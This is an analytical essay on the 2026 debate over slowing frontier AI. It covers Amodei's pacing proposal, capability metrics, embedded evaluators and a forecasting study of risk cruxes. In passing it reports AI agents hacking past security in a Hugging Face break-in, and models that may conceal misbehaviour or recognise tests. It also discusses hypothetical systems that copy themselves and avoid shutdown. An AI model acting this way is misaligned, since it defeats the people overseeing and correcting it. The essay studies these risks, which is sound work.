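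The recruiting story is evidence for redirection because it describes practices spreading between companies. It also suggests that safety work could speed up the company doing it. If good researchers join Anthropic because of its caution, its models improve faster. The industry as a whole speeds up if those researchers would otherwise have stayed out of AI, but not if they would have done the same work elsewhere.

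Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead in both capability and safety makes its rivals race in both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety practices are, in his view, far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei says the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the argument that a company must lead.

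### Whether warnings fed the hype

Marcus makes a similar criticism of public warnings in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who announced the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) wanted to slow its development but accelerated it. In his account, their forecasts gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. The companies grew rich, and the government became eager to control the technology. Marcus objects to the exaggerated timelines, but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

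The mechanism is plausible, but the companies made such forecasts themselves, without the warnings. Investors could also try the products. To show that the warnings mattered, someone would have to find investors or officials who acted because of them and would not have acted on the companies' promises alone.

Marcus's argument also relies on the forecasts having been badly wrong. In a passage he drafted in 2025 and published with the essay, he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as completing code. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that judgement outdated. If the technology was advancing quickly, much of the money would probably have come without the people who feared it. Their warnings could still have brought some of it sooner, which would have made development happen earlier but not necessarily faster.

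### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from his company, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argues for slowing down and proposes three steps. His first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second is the Hugging Face break-in, which he thinks every developer should treat as its own failure.

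1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because of legal obstacles.
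3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, not to stop training them. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or hack anyone, and compares studying alignment in those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

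That argument depends on people using the time to improve alignment methods. If capabilities stood still for a year without such improvement, the next model would be just as dangerous, only a year later. Slowing development also helps more if researchers can make progress on alignment by studying current models than if each new generation has faults that nobody could have studied earlier.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support. But Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk was therefore predicting that development would be redirected. Withholding releases would protect people from customers who misuse a model, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during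 OpenAI's own testing.

Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports both reactions. It also reports interpretations of the essay, which range from marketing before Anthropic's flotation to a plan that falls far short of stopping the technology. American company leaders later signed a joint commitment at the White House. Robert Wright, in his conversation with Shapira, described it as the companies' promise to police themselves.

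In November Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing with independent audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz supports most of these rules but doubts they would bind an unwilling company, which could write a risk report that meets the letter of the law and reveals little.

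### What a speed limit would measure

Limiting the pace of frontier development requires a way to measure it, and the obvious measures have faults. Governments could limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to define, but this would not limit gains from better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a sixth each year, a company held to a fixed amount of computing power could, within a year, build a model that would previously have needed six times that amount.

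OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* tokens that actually follow the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

Altman and Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each agreed threshold. They suggest that the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. They also say that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand.

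InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity changed over time, but the figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Indexes built from benchmarks capture reasoning better, though companies can tune their models to the tests. A speed limit based on any one of these measures would encourage developers to improve their models in ways that measure does not record.

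### Whether progress has slowed

No public measurement shows that frontier development has slowed since September, despite OpenAI's pauses and the loss of GPT-6.1. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch index. That was five points above GPT-6 Astra, a gain that takes more than four months at the usual rate. The Epoch Brief of 11 November noted that the score was above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it within days.

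This does not yet show that the call to slow down failed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports the acceleration alongside Amodei's essay, but METR's work ended only 47 days after the essay appeared, and most of what it measured happened earlier. If Anthropic had cut its rate of improvement by a quarter the day the essay appeared, its score 47 days later would have been less than half a point lower at 14 points a year, or less than one point lower at twice that rate. No index could detect a difference that small. The delay in pretraining would also not be visible until the affected models were finished.

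The evidence on safety practices is a little clearer. Embedded evaluation has spread, though so far in a weakened form. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Amodei, as expected in a race to the top, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much narrower than Altman had promised. Assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with anyone other than approved staff, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement.

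### How to find the cause

The effect of safety work on the pace of development is hard to measure because no one can observe the same laboratory with and without its safety staff. Anthropic and Google differ in their computing power, researchers and products as well as in their safety work, so a difference in pace between them could have many causes. Comparing a company with its own past is no easier, because companies do more safety work when their models become more alarming. For example, OpenAI expanded its monitoring as Astra became better at hacking, and Amodei called for a slowdown because progress had sped up. Safety work and capability would therefore rise together even if safety work slowed capability gains.

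A new rule offers a better comparison if it applies to only some developers. Suppose that both groups gain 14 index points a year before the rule takes effect, and that afterwards the regulated companies gain 16 and the exempt ones 20. The regulated companies have sped up, but if both groups would have gained equally without the rule, it has made the regulated companies' gains four points a year smaller. However, there are few frontier companies, and a rule aimed at the frontier would cover nearly all of them. Companies may also prepare before the rule takes effect, and exempt developers may learn from the regulated companies' models, in which case slowing one group would slow the other.

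Companies could also record the reason for each delay, along with the planned and actual dates, who made the decision, and what work continued in the meantime. If a model came out six weeks late, staff might attribute three weeks to a failed alignment test, two to a shortage of chips and one to a government request. Only the three weeks for the failed test would count as the effect of the company's own safety work. A company might prefer to call a commercial delay a safety delay, so staff should record the reason at the time, and an outsider should be able to compare it with the test results.

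That outsider would need better access than evaluators have now. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Its task is to find out whether models might work secretly against their developers, not to measure how fast they are improving. To measure pace, evaluators would need every internal model's score on a fixed set of tests and the date its training ended. They could publish each score relative to a starting month, which would show the rate of improvement without revealing the methods. METR's figure of 1.9 shows that a company can allow this kind of disclosure.

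A company could run an experiment to measure how a safeguard affects its own research. In August OpenAI was moving its research into more secure environments, and much of the work had to wait. It moved safety and alignment research first, so the groups that moved early and late were not comparable. If it had randomly chosen the order in which similar capability projects moved, it could have compared the progress of those that moved in the first month with those that moved in the third. The difference would measure how much research time that one safeguard took, but not what the company would be like without any safety staff.

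## Which forecasts and observations would move each side

The value of slowing development depends on how dangerous the systems are, and some critics complain that advocates have made their claims about danger impossible to test. Barnett and his co-authors make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. On Lex Fridman's podcast, Marc Andreessen argued that the whole case for existential risk contains no testable hypothesis and that claims of this kind are religious speculation rather than science. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyzes that interview step by step. The theory that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win is an obvious target for this criticism, because advocates can count misbehavior as confirmation and suspect concealment when models behave well.

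### When two theories predict the same thing

Advocates answer that the critics' theory is often just as untested. Suppose two engineers agree that the water behind a dam will rise by a metre a month, but one expects the dam to burst at 20 metres and the other expects it to hold. If the water reaches 12 metres on schedule, that doesn't favour either prediction, and it would be odd for the second engineer to call only the first one's theory untestable. Similarly, if an advocate and a critic both expect AI to become more capable and behave mostly well for the next three years, seeing that happen wouldn't favour either view.

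The reply works when both theories give the same probability to everything people can observe in the meantime. It fails when only one theory makes a prediction that those observations could refute. Suppose the second engineer says that a sound dam will show no cracks below 15 metres, while the first says that a doomed dam may or may not crack beforehand. An inspection could refute the second engineer but not the first, so each inspection that finds no such cracks should count in the second engineer's favour. An advocate who allows for any pattern of behaviour before a catastrophe is in the first engineer's position.

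Someone who puts p(doom) at 5 per cent because nobody understands these systems doesn't need a detailed theory of them, but putting it at 99 per cent means claiming to understand them well. That understanding ought to produce some unusual predictions about weaker systems too.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a slow test. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there is no danger. Ten such years would therefore shift the odds towards "no danger" by a factor of only 1.1. The factor would be two if the competing view had put the chance of catastrophe in that time at 50 per cent.

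### A search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find cruxes, questions that would be settled sooner than the larger dispute and whose answers would change their view of it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, online discussion and video calls over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

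Both groups barely changed their forecasts. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they changed so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not have counted. One reader of the researchers' summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading.

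Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and their p(doom) if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the p(doom) that a no would imply, then calculated two measures. The value of information is how much a person's p(doom) would change, on average, if they learned the answer. The value of discrimination is how much learning the answer would narrow or widen the gap between two people's p(doom). Both measures use a logarithmic scale, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

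| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Concerned p(doom) if yes / no | Sceptics' p(doom) if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
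| The median superforecaster's p(doom) reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly model after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

*Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.*

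The METR question did most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, the sceptic would rise to 0.22 and the concerned participant to 30.5, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it is no, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4 and the gap would shrink to 19.2. The pair's combined estimate of a yes was 22 per cent, which gives an expected gap of 21.5 points according to the researchers, or 21.7 using the figures above. On either figure, the best crux would be expected to remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement, and most of that reduction would come from seven more years without such abilities reassuring people who had expected them.

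Someone whose p(doom) is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising it above 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1 per cent already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Sceptics can therefore be open to evidence and still expect, on average, to change their estimates very little.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A change among alignment researchers would have cut the concerned group's median p(doom) to 6 per cent, but would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast. Participants probably saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Even so, an expert's change of mind may persuade only the side that already respected that expert.

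The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence about how quickly AI is advancing might therefore matter more to the sceptics than their answers about particular abilities suggest.

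### How the questions have fared

The answer to the mathematics question is already known to be yes. The question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists, and in November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The sceptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group had, which is a small point in favour of their forecasting. By the participants' own estimates, the result should hardly change anyone's p(doom). The concerned group even expected to be slightly less worried after a yes, though with 11 people spending about ten minutes each on the question, that may be noise.

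The July break-in at Hugging Face partly fits the question about power-seeking, which counts hacking on a system's own initiative. But that question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the model, and ending a test run may not qualify. The break-in does not answer the METR question either, because the agents could not keep the access they had gained. In November, Dario Amodei was still asking for legislation to make testing compulsory.

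Some of the answers look unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the sceptics gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies. When they later spent about an hour on a similar question, they gave a 50 per cent chance to at least five of the 12, a harder target. The concerned group's forecast fell from 65 to 36 per cent. The researchers also asked twice about two AI disasters of increasing size. In the quick version, the concerned group's median p(doom) would have risen to 37 per cent if the answer turned out to be yes. In the longer version, it would have fallen to 17 per cent, with individual answers ranging from 6 to 90 per cent.

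People also misjudged what would change their minds. The concerned participants had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their p(doom). Yet six of the 11 became less worried during the study, and three of the six gave the growing attention of politicians and the public as the reason. One lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. Their view of how people would respond had changed even though no model had become safer, and few technical tests would measure that response.

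### Where opposing arguments divide

Truong and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in what people say rather than in their forecasts. They used language models to break podcast guests' arguments into five kinds of premise:

- factual, about what is true now
- forecast, about what will happen
- causal, about what leads to what
- definitional, about what a word covers
- evaluative, about what is good or bad

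Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, meaning disagreements that do not depend on an earlier one. In the later version of the paper, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk. About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were causal, 26 per cent were forecasts and 11 per cent were evaluative.

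If this is right, most of the dispute is about how AI works and what it will do, which research could in principle settle. Andreessen's and Yudkowsky's arguments show why settling it may still be hard. Andreessen starts from what counts as science and objects that the case for AI risk can't be tested. He also sees a contradiction in imagining a system that is clever enough to destroy the world but follows a rule blindly. (Advocates would say that the system understands the rule but has a different goal.) Yudkowsky starts from the point at which a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. That premise is testable even if his conclusion is not, and the agents of July 2026 got past security measures. Andreessen's objection about testing is therefore too broad, although testing one of Yudkowsky's premises doesn't settle the others.

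There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the percentages. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models tend to attribute too many disagreements to causal beliefs, the largest category here. Speakers also rarely state their values, so in the first version of the paper the models had to supply more than 90 per cent of the moral premises. If a model fills in the same obvious value for both speakers, they will appear to agree on values. The scheme also has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief, so it handles Andreessen's main complaint badly.

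The two versions of the paper also differ on the same pair of interviews, with Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The first version lists one root disagreement between them, a factual one about whether people can control advanced AI by design. The second lists three: whether AI will improve gradually, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of countermeasures applies when a failure allows no second chance. The second list is more useful, and human reviewers who checked a sample of the newer output found few errors. But the list changed when the method changed, so the technique is better for suggesting questions than for determining how many there are.

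### The advocates' forecasting record

Casey Mock, whose essay Marcus quotes with approval, writes that the forecasts of people who predict doom have been "nearly without exception, wrong". He thinks these forecasters assume that politics is stable and that officials will respond sensibly to careful arguments, without allowing for bad faith, impulsiveness or personal rivalries. Marcus gives the example of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who turned to OpenAI when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

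The passage does not list the forecasts it says failed, and its claim is hard to defend for forecasts about technology. In 2007 the organisation now called MIRI published an essay suggesting that an AI could act through the internet without a robot body, earn money and prove the Riemann hypothesis. *AI 2027* warned about the effects of training on long tasks a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Marcus, by contrast, wrote in the summer of 2025 that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models truly acted without human intervention.

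*AI 2027* deserves more credit than the 2007 essay because it made a more specific claim, which could more easily have proved wrong. The essay gave no date, so slow progress in AI could not have refuted it. Yudkowsky's older emphasis on clever algorithms over computing power looked mistaken while companies were improving their models mainly by making them larger, but it looks better now that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress.

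Nobody can calculate a success rate from examples like these, because people choose them in hindsight from decades of writing. The institute's questions are a fairer test, since participants wrote down their probabilities in 2023. The questions will also test Mock's complaint about politics. If in 2030 the United States still does not require testing before release, the sceptics' forecast of 10 per cent will have been far more accurate than the concerned group's 80 per cent.

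How well someone predicted AI's capabilities is weak evidence about catastrophe, as with Pinker's guesses about language models. The advocates' correct predictions should count mainly against critics whose reassurance depended on AI staying weak.

### Dated tests of the risk

The table lists observations that should change minds, with deadlines. The last three rows adapt the institute's questions. The thresholds in the first three rows are arbitrary, but setting them in advance makes them harder for either side to move later.

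| Observation | Deadline | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successive models from one developer, each more capable than the last, break their limits less often on the same secret tests | End of 2028 | Advocate less worried | Critic more worried |
| A fix for one kind of misbehaviour keeps most of its effect on outsiders' tests of situations unlike the training | End of 2027 | Advocate less worried | Critic more worried |
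| Auditors find nine in ten of the hidden goals that another team has planted in capable models | End of 2028 | Advocate less worried | Critic who relies on catching faults more worried |
| METR or a similar group concludes that a model can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory | End of 2030 | Critic much more worried, advocate a little more | Advocate a little less worried, critic almost unmoved |
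| An AI acting without orders causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | End of 2030 | Both more worried | Both slightly less worried |
| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI and puts it to use without permission | End of 2030 | Both more worried | Advocate slightly less worried |

The early signs are mixed on both of the first two rows, from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's 2026 experiments.

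A good result on the first test should also count for less than a bad one. Suppose a critic thinks it 90 per cent likely that the rate of misbehaviour will fall, because engineers repair faults. An advocate might say 60 per cent, because models that had only become better at recognising tests would also seem to improve. A fall would then be 1.5 times as likely under the critic's theory as under the advocate's, but if the rate did not fall, that result would be four times as likely under the advocate's.

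If testers can show that the models did not know they were being tested, the advocate can no longer attribute a fall to concealment. The advocate might then have given a fall only a 30 per cent chance, and the same fall would favour the critic by 3 to 1. Critics who expect good news therefore have as much reason as advocates to want tests that models cannot recognise.
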